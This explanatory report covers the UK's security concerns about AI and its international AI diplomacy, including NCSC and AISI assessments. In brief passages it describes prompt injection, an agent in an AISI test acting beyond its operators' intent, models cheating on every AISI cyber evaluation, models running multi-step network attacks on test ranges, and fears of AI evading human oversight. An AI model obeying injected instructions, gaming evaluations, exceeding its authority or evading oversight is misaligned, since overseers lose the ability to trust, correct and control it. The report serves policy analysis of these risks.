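# The UK's national-security concerns about AI and its approach to international AI governance

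## Who speaks for the UK on AI and security, and what is an AI declaration?

In February 2025 the United Kingdom declined to sign the declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Sixty countries signed it, including China and India, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The United States also declined. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. That explanation raises the question of what the UK's security concerns about AI are and how far they influence its agreements with other countries.

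Most British policy in this area concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, program and analyse across many subjects, while a narrower system might only read X-rays. The models that count as frontier change quickly. The government's testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), found that recent models anyone can download perform about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models from four to seven months earlier.

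Britain builds few of these systems. A handful of companies in the United States and China do most of the advanced development (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026, *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*), and it is not clear on what terms the UK will have access to the results. That is one reason British ministers take an interest in international texts. In a statement to Parliament, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called the risks "inherently transnational" and said that no country could address them alone (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*).

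British documents repeatedly describe two kinds of danger from AI, misuse and loss of control. Misuse means that people use an AI system for a hostile or criminal purpose, such as a cyber attack or the development of a weapon. Loss of control means that a system acts outside human oversight and people cannot reliably correct or stop it. A government adopts a security framing when it describes AI chiefly as a source of threats like these to the state and public safety. International texts on AI also contain inclusivity principles, which are commitments to share AI's benefits, widen access to it, narrow the gaps between countries and protect rights. The Paris statement strongly emphasised these principles, pledging an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach.

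### What endorsing a declaration commits a state to

An AI declaration is a text that governments endorse at a summit and that creates no legal duties. Endorsing one is usually called "signing", though often the host just publishes the text with a list of the countries that support it, without anyone signing it. These texts go by different names, which don't determine their legal status. The Paris text is formally a "statement", but a British government spokesperson called it a "declaration", and press reports also used "agreement" and "communique".

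Whether a declaration is legally binding depends on what the participating states intended. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of lawyers that works to clarify international law, is drafting guidance on how to tell a treaty from a non-binding agreement. In *Non-legally binding international agreements*, Rolf Einar Fife (2026), the chair of its drafting committee, presented a provisional definition of a non-binding agreement in June 2026. It covers a written agreement between states or international organisations that does not by itself give them legal rights or duties, or bind them in any other way, under international law. A clause saying that the agreement is non-binding is normally enough to establish that intention, though other provisions may contradict it. Without such a clause, lawyers weigh several elements together, including the circumstances in which states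 adopted the text and how they behaved afterwards. An agreement can be a treaty even if its title suggests otherwise. In a dispute between Somalia and Kenya, the International Court of Justice held that a "memorandum of understanding" was a treaty.

Drafters use particular words to signal whether a text is meant to be binding. Jeremy Hill, a treaty lawyer and consultant to the Foreign Office, lists the differences. In a treaty, states "agree", the text has articles, and it "enters into force". In a non-binding instrument, states "accept", "approve" or "decide", the text has paragraphs instead of articles, and it "comes into effect". The AI summit texts are non-binding. They have no ratification clause and no tribunal to hear complaints that a country has ignored them.

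Parliament also has less say over declarations than over treaties. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, the government must lay a treaty that needs ratification before both Houses of Parliament for 21 sitting days. If the House of Commons votes against it, ministers must state why they still want to ratify, and a further 21 sitting days begin. The Commons could delay ratification indefinitely by repeatedly voting against it. The Lords can object to ratification but cannot block it. None of this applies to a declaration. According to the UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of international agreements*, the government need not even notify Parliament of a non-binding text, and MPs have no established route to debate one.

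Ministers therefore did not need a parliamentary vote to join the Paris statement or to refuse it. They send treaties to Parliament with an explanatory memorandum, but when they turn down a declaration, the only public record may be what they and their spokespeople choose to say.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Scottish Financial News' *UK signs first-ever global treaty on AI* reported that the UK was among the first to sign, in September 2024, alongside the United States and the European Union. A country that signs must not defeat the treaty's purpose, but it takes on the full duties only after it ratifies the treaty and the treaty enters into force. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect. The Council of Europe counts 21 signatories and one ratification,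 by the European Union in May 2026. The UK has yet to ratify the convention, and five months after signing it, the UK turned down a text with no legal force.

A declaration is not legally binding, so a country that endorses one mostly takes on a political commitment. Other governments and campaigners can quote that commitment back to the country, and negotiators at the next summit may use it as their starting point. Such commitments can be substantial, and some involve money. Fife noted that some members of the Commission think a non-binding agreement can count as evidence of how states interpret their binding treaties, so a declaration may still have some legal effect. Summits can also lead to new institutions. According to Narayan, AISI grew out of commitments made at Bletchley Park in 2023.

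### Four summits and three prime ministers

Governments have held four summits in the series so far. The UK started the series and has refused to sign the main text at only one summit, in Paris.

| Summit | Date | Host | Main text | Did the UK endorse it? | UK prime minister |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | November 2023 | UK | Bletchley Declaration | Yes | Rishi Sunak |
| Seoul | May 2024 | South Korea, with the UK | Seoul Declaration (leaders) and Seoul Ministerial Statement | Yes, both | Rishi Sunak |
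| Paris | February 2025 | France, with India | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | No | Keir Starmer |
| New Delhi | February 2026 | India | New Delhi Declaration | Yes | Keir Starmer |

Sunak, a Conservative, made AI safety a personal project and held the first summit at Bletchley Park, the site of Britain's wartime codebreaking. He called a general election on the second day of the Seoul meeting and lost it. Starmer took office for Labour in July 2024, and Andy Burnham, also Labour, replaced him in July 2026. Burnham has added no summit text to the record in the table, but his government is preparing for the UK's presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027. It wants to use the presidency to reach an agreement on AI safety, which it calls the Manchester Compact.

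The change of party in 2024 does not by itself explain why the UK refused the Paris declaration, since it accepted the New Delhi one under the same prime minister. Labour also kept much of the institutional setup it inherited. Cavanaugh and Singer write that over three years, Conservative and Labour governments both built up the country's capacity to influence international debate on AI, with AISI as the "anchor".

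### Who assesses the threats

Three intelligence agencies watch for threats to the UK. MI5, the Security Service, works against espionage, terrorism and sabotage at home, under the authority of the Home Secretary. MI6, formally the Secret Intelligence Service, gathers intelligence abroad. GCHQ intercepts and analyses communications and helps protect the country's networks. MI6 and GCHQ answer to the Foreign Secretary. The Joint Intelligence Committee, in the Cabinet Office, assesses secret and open material for ministers, and very little of its work becomes public.

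Outsiders learn most about the agencies' view of AI from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises the public and businesses on cyber threats. Much of its work is practical. In August 2026, for example, it published advice on securely deploying AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little human involvement. The heads of MI5 and MI6 occasionally give speeches, which are useful but much less detailed.

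AISI is a research organisation and collects no secret intelligence. Its main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Narayan gives it three jobs: to build a scientific understanding of the most advanced systems and their risks, to work with developers on security before they release a model, and to give the government independent evidence. Sunak's government founded it as the AI Safety Institute. Peter Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, announced the change from "Safety" to "Security" three days after the Paris summit closed.

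The institute's main asset is its early access to AI models. According to Cavanaugh and Singer, it was the only body outside the United States that the American company Anthropic gave early access to its Mythos models in 2026. However, it is not a regulator. When a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 whether the government would give AISI binding regulatory functions, Baroness Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that the institute was committed to scientific research into the most serious risks, and that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. On that description, AISI can warn ministers about a model but cannot order a company to withhold it.

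AISI and the NCSC overlap on cyber security and work together. After an AI agent in one of AISI's own tests acted beyond what its operators intended, the institute used NCSC advice to tighten its test environments. The two bodies sit in different parts of government, and AISI's place changed in 2026. It had belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Sunak created in 2023 and Burnham broke up within days of taking office. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* of 22 July 2026 moved AISI and responsibility for AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. A press release two days later, the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, specified that the institute would be in a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which also houses No 10. AISI's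 website still carried the old department's name at the end of November.

Heloise Dunlop called the break-up of DSIT a mistake in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank. She argued that the AI minister had lost a united department and now had duties in two. Cyber security policy went to the department for digital matters and culture. In SC Media UK's *How The UK's Recent Cabinet Changes Could Impact Cybersecurity*, Grace Carter of the software company Elastic asked whether AI and cyber policy could stay coordinated from different parts of government, given how closely AISI and the NCSC need to collaborate. The objection carries weight for domestic regulation, but the move may well help summit diplomacy, because the people who test the models now belong to the same office as the prime minister.

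### Who decides what to sign

Ministers make the decisions, with advice from the agencies and AISI. *UK Treaties*, from the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), confirms that the Foreign Secretary is formally responsible for concluding treaties, even when another department leads the negotiation. FCDO lawyers must also have the chance to comment on every draft treaty.

Declarations leave more room for whoever runs summit policy, which on AI meant No 10 and the technology department (DSIT). Six days after the Bletchley summit, a Commons committee took evidence on AI governance from Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, and Emran Mian, a director general at DSIT. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) lists no witnesses from the Foreign Office or the agencies. In February 2025, a government spokesperson and Downing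 Street, not GCHQ, MI5 or AISI, publicly explained why the UK had refused the Paris text. This limits what can be concluded from the agencies' publications. An NCSC warning about AI and hacking shows what ministers had reason to worry about, but further evidence is needed to show that the worry decided their choice.

The ministers concerned have changed since then. The UK government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) names Ed Miliband as Foreign Secretary and Dan Jarvis as Security Minister, a post shared between the Home Office and the Cabinet Office. Narayan holds the AI post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the business department. Akin Gump's *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026) treats his promotion as a sign of greater attention to AI. That is fair, although he attends Cabinet as a minister of state, whereas Kyle, who was responsible for AI at the time of the Paris summit, was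 a full member.

The line between adviser and decision-maker is also less clear in practice than on an organisation chart. Until the end of September 2026 Jade Leung was both the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI and AISI's chief technology officer, so she helped to run the tests and also advised the prime minister on policy. She then became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the new AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Henry de Zoete, one of AISI's directors, had earlier advised Sunak on AI. On 29 November 2026 he and his fellow director Nate Burnikell wrote directly to Burnham, and No 10 published their message the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

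## What dangers from advanced AI do UK security bodies describe?

British security bodies describe six main dangers from AI: cyber attack, help with chemical and biological weapons, serious crime such as fraud and child sexual abuse, interference by hostile states, terrorism, and loss of control. They have said far more in public about some of these dangers than others. The NCSC has published three assessments of AI and cyber attack since January 2024, and its analysts attach a probability to most of their judgements. On terrorism and election interference, the main public statement is two sentences in a speech by the head of MI5.

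### Cyber attack

The NCSC published the earliest assessment, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, on 24 January 2024, less than three months after the Bletchley summit. The NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. It expected AI to help attackers most with social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving away information or access. A language model can write a convincing email without the spelling and grammar mistakes that often expose a fraudulent one. The NCSC thought more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025 because they required expertise, money and good training data. It also assumed there would be no breakthrough in "transformative AI" during the period, and advised keeping that assumption under review.

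Phrases like "almost certainly" have fixed meanings in these documents. British intelligence analysts share a scale called the probability yardstick, which assigns each phrase a percentage range. The table below gives the ranges, with examples from the second assessment, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025).

| Term | Approximate probability | Judgement in the May 2025 assessment |
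|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% | Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Not used |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks emerge by 2027 |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences lag or stay the same |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | The release of capable open-source models makes it easier to build similar models and AI hacking tools |
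| Highly likely | 80–90% | AI tools give more states and groups the means to break into systems |
| Almost certain | 95% or more | AI keeps making parts of a cyber intrusion more effective and efficient |

Some of the terms are easy to misread. A "realistic possibility" means slightly less than even odds, though it sounds like a strong warning. "Unlikely" can mean a chance of up to about one in three, so in 2025 the NCSC was not dismissing the idea of fully automated attacks.

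By then the NCSC was focusing less on deceptive emails and more on flaws in software. It thought the most significant development would highly likely be AI that helps attackers find such flaws and write the code to exploit them. When a software company publishes a security fix, it also reveals the flaw, and attackers race to exploit it before users install the fix. The NCSC said the time between disclosure and exploitation had shrunk to days and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. The assessment also said that AI systems can themselves give an attacker a way in, a danger the first assessment had set aside. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker feeds a model instructions that make it misbehave. If the model has access to a company's other systems, the attacker may reach those too.

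Pat McFadden, then a senior Cabinet Office minister, presented these findings at CYBERUK, the government's annual cyber conference. Tech Monitor quoted him as saying that the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment". The published version includes the conclusions and probabilities but not the secret material behind them.

Ministers tend to speak more firmly than the analysts. At the same conference a year later, Jarvis (2026), in *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026*, said that AI was already finding vulnerabilities in critical systems faster than any human team could patch them. Jarvis pointed to Anthropic's Mythos model, which had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems during testing, some more than twenty years old. The speech gave no probabilities, and it conflated finding a flaw with carrying out an attack, which the NCSC treats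 separately because finding a flaw is only one step.

The NCSC issued its most prominent warning on 3 November 2026, with its annual review. The NCSC's news page *Cyber chief* (2026) carried the headline that the UK was facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Specifically, the NCSC forecast a ransomware attack involving AI-powered malware by 2028. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. News agencies reported different probabilities for this forecast. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), a Reuters report, gave it as "highly likely", which means 80–90% on the yardstick. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026), an Associated Press report, gave it as "likely", which means 55–75%.

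Ransomware already hits British public services, so the warning is less dramatic than it sounds. O'Sullivan (2026), in *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*, listed several Scottish cases, including an attack that crippled the Western Isles council in November 2023. Auditors found that many of the weaknesses behind it had been identified in 2021–22 but not fixed. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, expected an "unprecedented rise" in incidents across the country because attackers can now find and exploit old weaknesses on a huge scale, not because of new kinds of attack.

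According to O'Sullivan, the NCSC's companion paper *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) says it is highly likely that AI will be a routine part of hacking by states, including Russia and China, by 2028. The NCSC expects attackers to use AI mainly to speed up and expand what they already do, rather than to hand whole attacks over to autonomous systems. AI can also help find new weaknesses in important software. ABC News noted that a week earlier, governments and companies had rushed to fix two critical flaws that AI had helped to discover in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of the world's websites.

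The official count of serious incidents had fallen by the time of the warning. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, cites the NCSC's 2025 review, which classed 204 of 429 incidents as "nationally significant". In the year to the end of August 2026, the NCSC classed 80 of 337 incidents that way, as O'Sullivan reported. A fall in one year does not disprove a forecast about the next two, but it does mean that the warning depends more on a judgement about what AI can do than on a trend in serious attacks. But on 30 November, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that there had been more AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, and that AI had assisted an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)). The next day the NCSC published a blog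 post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), whose title was stronger than anything in its 2024 or 2025 assessments.

### How a threat assessment reasons

A threat assessment usually covers who might attack (the actor), whether they want to (intent), whether they can (capability) and what they would attack (the target). The threat depends on these factors in combination, so neither a hostile group without skills nor a friendly state with many hackers poses much threat.

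In January 2024 the NCSC used this approach to estimate the "uplift", or help, that AI would give different attackers. Its four ratings, from lowest to highest, are minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift and significant uplift.

| | Highly capable states | Other capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime groups | Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists |
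|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | High | High | Opportunistic |
| Existing capability | Highly skilled, well resourced | Skilled in cyber, some limits on resources | Novice skills, limited resources |
| Researching the target | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Phishing and stealing passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Making malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
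| Moving through the network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Taking data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

For example, in 2024 a gang called INC Ransom threatened to release three terabytes of data from NHS Dumfries and Galloway, a Scottish health board, and later published stolen files that included confidential patient information. O'Sullivan mentions no role for AI in this attack, so it can serve as a baseline. INC Ransom is an organised crime group, which puts it in the middle column of the table, and its intent is high because it wants money. The health board is an attractive target because it holds private records and cannot easily suspend its services.

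AI mostly changes the gang's capability. On the 2024 estimates, it would help the gang write better phishing emails and find the most damaging stolen files, but it would barely help the gang move between computers inside the board's network, which still took human skill. The 2025 assessment adds that the gang could now use AI to exploit a known flaw before the board installed the fix. It also says skilled criminals would highly likely sell AI tools "as a service", so groups that could not have attempted the attack before might now try it. The health board would then face more attackers, and faster ones, with the same aims as INC Ransom had in 2024.

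The NCSC concluded in its 2026 review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat*, that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors but is highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency with which they operate.

Horne applied the same reasoning to China. The Straits Times quoted him as saying that it "highly likely has the intent and is best positioned" to use AI against critical infrastructure and other strategic targets. China's intent is much harder to check from outside than its capability. Researchers can study past intrusions and test Chinese AI models, but evidence of intent is likely to be secret.

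China rejects the claim. *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat* (Guo and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quoted Xiao Xinguang of the Chinese security company Antiy, who called the claim mudslinging and said that Western countries had done the most to turn AI into a weapon. The article also cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos in offensive cyber operations. That is a fair reminder that the NCSC's public assessments cover threats to the UK but not what the UK and its allies do themselves, though it doesn't show that the judgement about China is wrong.

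A government can rarely change a criminal's intent, so it works on the other elements. Most of the NCSC's advice is about protecting the target by installing updates, limiting administrator access and backing up important data. Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, made the same appeal when the 2026 review came out, calling cyber security "part of the front line defense of our nation", ABC News reported. O'Sullivan reports new funding for protection too, with £60 million for the first phase of a national "Cyber Shield" of AI agents that detect and respond to attacks, and £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses across the economy.

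Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 NCSC assessment recommends an international agreement on AI. The case for one has to rest on their findings about attackers' capabilities. If attackers gain new abilities from models that foreign companies build, then what those companies release, and with what safeguards, affects British security. Ministers can infer this from the NCSC's work, although neither assessment draws that conclusion.

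### Terrorism, hostile states, weapons and crime

Outside cyber security, the agencies have published much less about AI. The most important text is the annual threat speech that the Director General of MI5 gave on 16 October 2025, *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (McCallum, 2025). He said that would-be terrorists "already try to harness AI" for propaganda, weapons research and studying their targets, and that state actors use it "to manipulate elections and sharpen their cyber attacks".

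McCallum stated both as present facts, without the probability terms that the NCSC uses, and gave no examples. He gave figures elsewhere in the speech, saying that MI5 and the police had disrupted 19 late-stage attack plots since the start of 2020 and that the number of people under investigation for state threats had risen by 35% in a year, but he did not connect any of his figures to AI. He also did not claim that the terrorists had succeeded, and the word "try" leaves open whether AI has given them anything they could not have found elsewhere.

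The agencies give even less detail about election interference. The NCSC left influence operations out of its 2025 assessment, which covers only intrusion into computer systems. McCallum described Russia-based figures who use online platforms to spread violence and division in the UK, but he called these attempts "largely unsuccessful" and did not mention AI in that passage. States may well be using AI to manipulate elections, but the agencies have given the public very little to help it judge how much difference this makes.

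McCallum referred to "weapons research" without specifying what kind. Ministers have mentioned chemical and biological weapons more clearly when discussing AISI. When Kyle announced the institute's new name in February 2025, he listed them among the risks it would concentrate on, along with cyber attacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The most explicit official concern about these weapons therefore comes from the technology department and its testers, who focus on capability and measure whether a model gives useful help. No British agency has published a judgement on which groups want to use AI for such a weapon, or on how likely they are to succeed, in the way that the NCSC has for cyber attacks.

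Fraud and child sexual abuse are mainly matters for the police and the National Crime Agency, which leads the fight against serious and organised crime. The NCSC covers fraud only where it overlaps with hacking, though its forecast about convincing phishing emails applies to many ordinary scams, since both depend on deceiving someone. Its 2024 and 2025 assessments do not mention child sexual abuse. Kyle's announcement included a new criminal misuse team at AISI, run jointly with the Home Office, that would study how abusers use AI to make abuse images of children and how to stop them.

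These crimes fit the usual reasoning well, since each involves a person with a motive and AI makes the act easier. It is less obvious why they are national security matters. McCallum distinguished violent crimes by motive, counting those with a terrorist or foreign state behind them as national security matters, but not those that come from a personal grievance or mental disturbance. Jarvis drew the boundary much more widely. After describing the cyber attack on Jaguar Land Rover as a brazen act of criminality, he said that the cyber security of British business "is a matter of national security". When the government complains that an international text neglects national security, it could be using the term in either sense.

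### Loss of control

McCallum discussed loss of control separately, as "one last risk". He said MI5 needed to examine possible future dangers from "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". He mentioned the risk of hype, said he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios" and called himself on the whole a tech optimist. He did not estimate how likely these dangers were, and said only that it would be reckless to ignore the potential for harm.

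Part of the reason for this caution may be that the usual questions about an attacker's identity, motive and target don't work here. In the health board example, an analyst can name the gang and say what it wants. If an AI system escapes its operators' control, there may be no hostile actor, since the developers and the customer who set its task may all have meant well. McCallum acknowledged the problem when he said that AI "may never 'mean' us harm". There is also no obvious target, because the damage depends on which systems the AI can reach.

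Testers can measure an AI model's capability. In place of intent, they have to study how the model tends to behave, for instance whether it follows instructions when it has no sign of being monitored. This is closer to how engineers assess the safety of an aircraft than to how MI5 assesses a spy. A government can expel a spy, prosecute a hacker or impose sanctions on a state, but none of these measures deters software, so the government has to rely on the companies that build and run the systems.

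The UK has good reason to limit what it shares with China if the danger is a Chinese cyber attack. But China has the same interest as the UK in preventing anyone from losing control of a very capable system, so an agreement to prevent this has a serious gap if it leaves China out. McCallum said there were good reasons "just on security grounds" for keeping a substantive relationship with China, because it gives the UK a stronger position to push back when China crosses a line, but he did not make the argument about a shared interest in controlling AI.

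Computer scientists have discussed loss of control over AI since the early days of their field, according to a House of Lords Library briefing. Governments took it up at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, where their declaration mentioned unintended problems of control. The NCSC's public work on AI at the time dealt with hackers. Its January 2024 assessment effectively set loss of control aside by assuming no breakthrough in transformative AI, and its May 2025 assessment described only people who misuse AI or attack it. MI5 added loss of control to its annual threat update in October 2025 as a possible future threat. The House of Lords Library still described its likelihood and impact as uncertain.

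By the end of November 2026, Prime Minister Burnham had told the parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He quoted a letter from AISI, whose directors said they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them (The Straits Times). Ministers' warnings about cyber attacks repeated the intelligence agencies' assessments, but as far as is publicly known, the summit addressed loss of control before MI5 did. British diplomacy on AI has therefore not simply carried out what the agencies asked for.

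### What the agencies leave out

The assessments and speeches do not cover whether AI discriminates against women or ethnic minorities, whether it will put people out of work, or whether poorer countries will share in its benefits. These subjects take up much of the Paris statement and other international texts on AI.

The law explains much of this. The Security Service Act 1989 confines MI5 to protecting national security, safeguarding the country's economic well-being against threats from abroad and supporting the police against serious crime. The Intelligence Services Act 1994 limits MI6 and GCHQ (including the NCSC) to similar purposes. If a bank's AI model turns down loan applicants because of their ethnicity, the bank may be breaking equality law, but investigating it is outside these agencies' remits. That work falls to other bodies, including the Equality and Human Rights Commission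 and the Information Commissioner's Office, so MI5's silence on bias is not evidence that it considers bias unimportant.

AISI differs from the agencies because ministers set its priorities. Kyle said in February 2025 that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, a political decision that a later minister could reverse. Ministers also decide, and can change, what the UK seeks in international talks. They are responsible for equality, employment and overseas aid as well as security, so the limits on the agencies cannot explain why a government puts security first in a negotiation.

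The agencies' work overlaps in part with the inclusivity principles. The January 2024 assessment opens with a comment from the government's cyber policy team, separate from the analysts' judgements, which cites the Bletchley Declaration's call for AI to be safe, human-centric and "responsible for the benefit of all". More substantially, the May 2025 assessment predicts a "digital divide" between systems that keep up with AI-enabled threats and a large number that don't. The NCSC judged this divide almost certain and saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI for cyber defence by 2027. The analysts had British organisations in mind, but countries that cannot afford good defences face the same problem. Attackers can also use a weakly defended network in one country to reach targets in another, so a security agency has its own reason to care about who has access to AI.

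## What evidence do the warnings rest on?

Official warnings about AI draw on tests of what models can do, past incidents, and forecasts. A test can show that a model is able to break into a network, but not that a criminal gang has used it to do so. A single attack on a government department causes real harm but doesn't establish a trend. Forecasts depend on judgement even when they start from good measurements.

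Most of the published measurements come from AISI. The broadest collection is its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of tests of more than 30 models. The government released it in December 2025 to "cut through hype and misinformation", according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The report has had only one edition so far, which covers models released up to October 2025. AISI has published results for some later models separately.

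AISI keeps the details of its most sensitive tasks secret to prevent misuse, so outside researchers cannot repeat those tests. It cautions that the results are not a forecast and may understate what models can do.

### Cyber attack

Many of AISI's cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". AISI grades the challenges by how much experience a person would need to solve them. At apprentice level, which takes up to about a year of experience, the success rate of the best models rose from under 9% in late 2023 to about 50% two years later. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could solve some expert-level challenges, which usually require more than ten years' experience.

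Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did far better in April 2026, solving 73% of the expert-level challenges, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. But each challenge tests a skill in isolation, and a real attack needs dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built simulated networks called cyber ranges. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network. The attack on it has 32 steps, from first looking around to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates it would take a human 20 hours. The other, "Cooling Tower", focuses on technology that runs industrial equipment. The table shows how many times each model completed the whole attack in ten attempts, including later results from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026.

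| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 | 3 |

In January 2024 the NCSC judged that AI gave attackers minimal help in moving through a network. The range results suggest that this judgement is out of date, at least for poorly protected networks. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended" business systems on its own once someone had given it access. The ranges had no defenders watching for intruders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI said it could not be sure how the model would do against a well-defended organisation.

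AISI also estimates how quickly models are improving. It tracks each model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, that the model completes on 80% of attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. The slower rate multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8 in a year, and the faster one by nearly six. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

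These rates are approximate, partly because the tests are becoming too easy for the newest models. Only six of the tasks take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It also caps how much text a model can process per task, which keeps results comparable over time but limits recent models' performance. Still, the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model from before Mythos is left out. AISI got a similar figure, 4.2 months, from data on software engineering tasks collected by METR, a research non-profit.

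In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut to the answer may score well without having the skill the test is meant to measure.

In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, which combined about 15 sets of tests into one index. The index mostly measures the ability to exploit known flaws. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. The index includes AISI's tests, so the review is only partly independent confirmation.

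Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview had made a big advance in finding flaws. At 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline, but companies were also spending much more on looking for them. In curl, a heavily checked code library, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools.

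Ministers have tended to emphasise AI's ability to find flaws. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, and Jarvis wrote in an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (2026), that AI was becoming capable of work that used to require rare expertise. Their first example was finding weaknesses. Their general claim holds up well, but the evidence of a sudden jump in ability is much stronger for exploiting flaws than for finding them.

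Defenders can use the same skills. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that two pilots had helped to find and fix over a thousand "potential" vulnerabilities in government systems. The summary at the top of the press release omits the word "potential", which matters because an AI tool's findings can include false alarms, as the curl example shows. Readers also can't tell from the total how many of the flaws were serious, or how many an older tool would have caught.

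The warning about cyber attack is backed by better measurements than any other official warning. The NCSC's forecast of AI-powered ransomware by 2028 is based on a capability that AISI has tested repeatedly and a judgement about what criminals will do with it.

### Chemical and biological weapons

AISI tests models on the knowledge and laboratory skills that a weapon-maker would need but that ordinary scientists also use. It doesn't ask them to build weapons. Its biology and chemistry question sets each contain over 280 open-ended questions, on subjects such as how to design an experiment. Other tests cover practical work. The table gives three of the main results from the Trends Report.

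| Task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answering open-ended biology questions | Experts with PhDs or similar experience, who scored 38% | The best models scored up to 60% higher |
| Advising on experiments that have gone wrong | Human experts, who scored 44% | The best models scored almost 90% higher |
| Writing a plan for a virus experiment, by non-experts with a frontier model | Non-experts with only the internet | 4.7 times the odds of a workable plan |

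The percentages in the last column are relative to the experts' scores. A score 60% higher than the experts' 38% is about 61%, so even the best models got many of the biology questions wrong. The bottom row gives odds. If one in ten people with only the internet wrote a workable plan, 4.7 times the odds would mean about one in three with AI. AISI put the plausible range at 2.8 to 7.9 times, so the help was probably substantial. It also checked some of the AI-written plans in a laboratory.

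A person with a good plan still has to carry it out. AISI says that novices in its internal studies could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks when they had access to a model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. This correlation doesn't prove that the model was the cause, because more determined people may both ask more questions and do better work.

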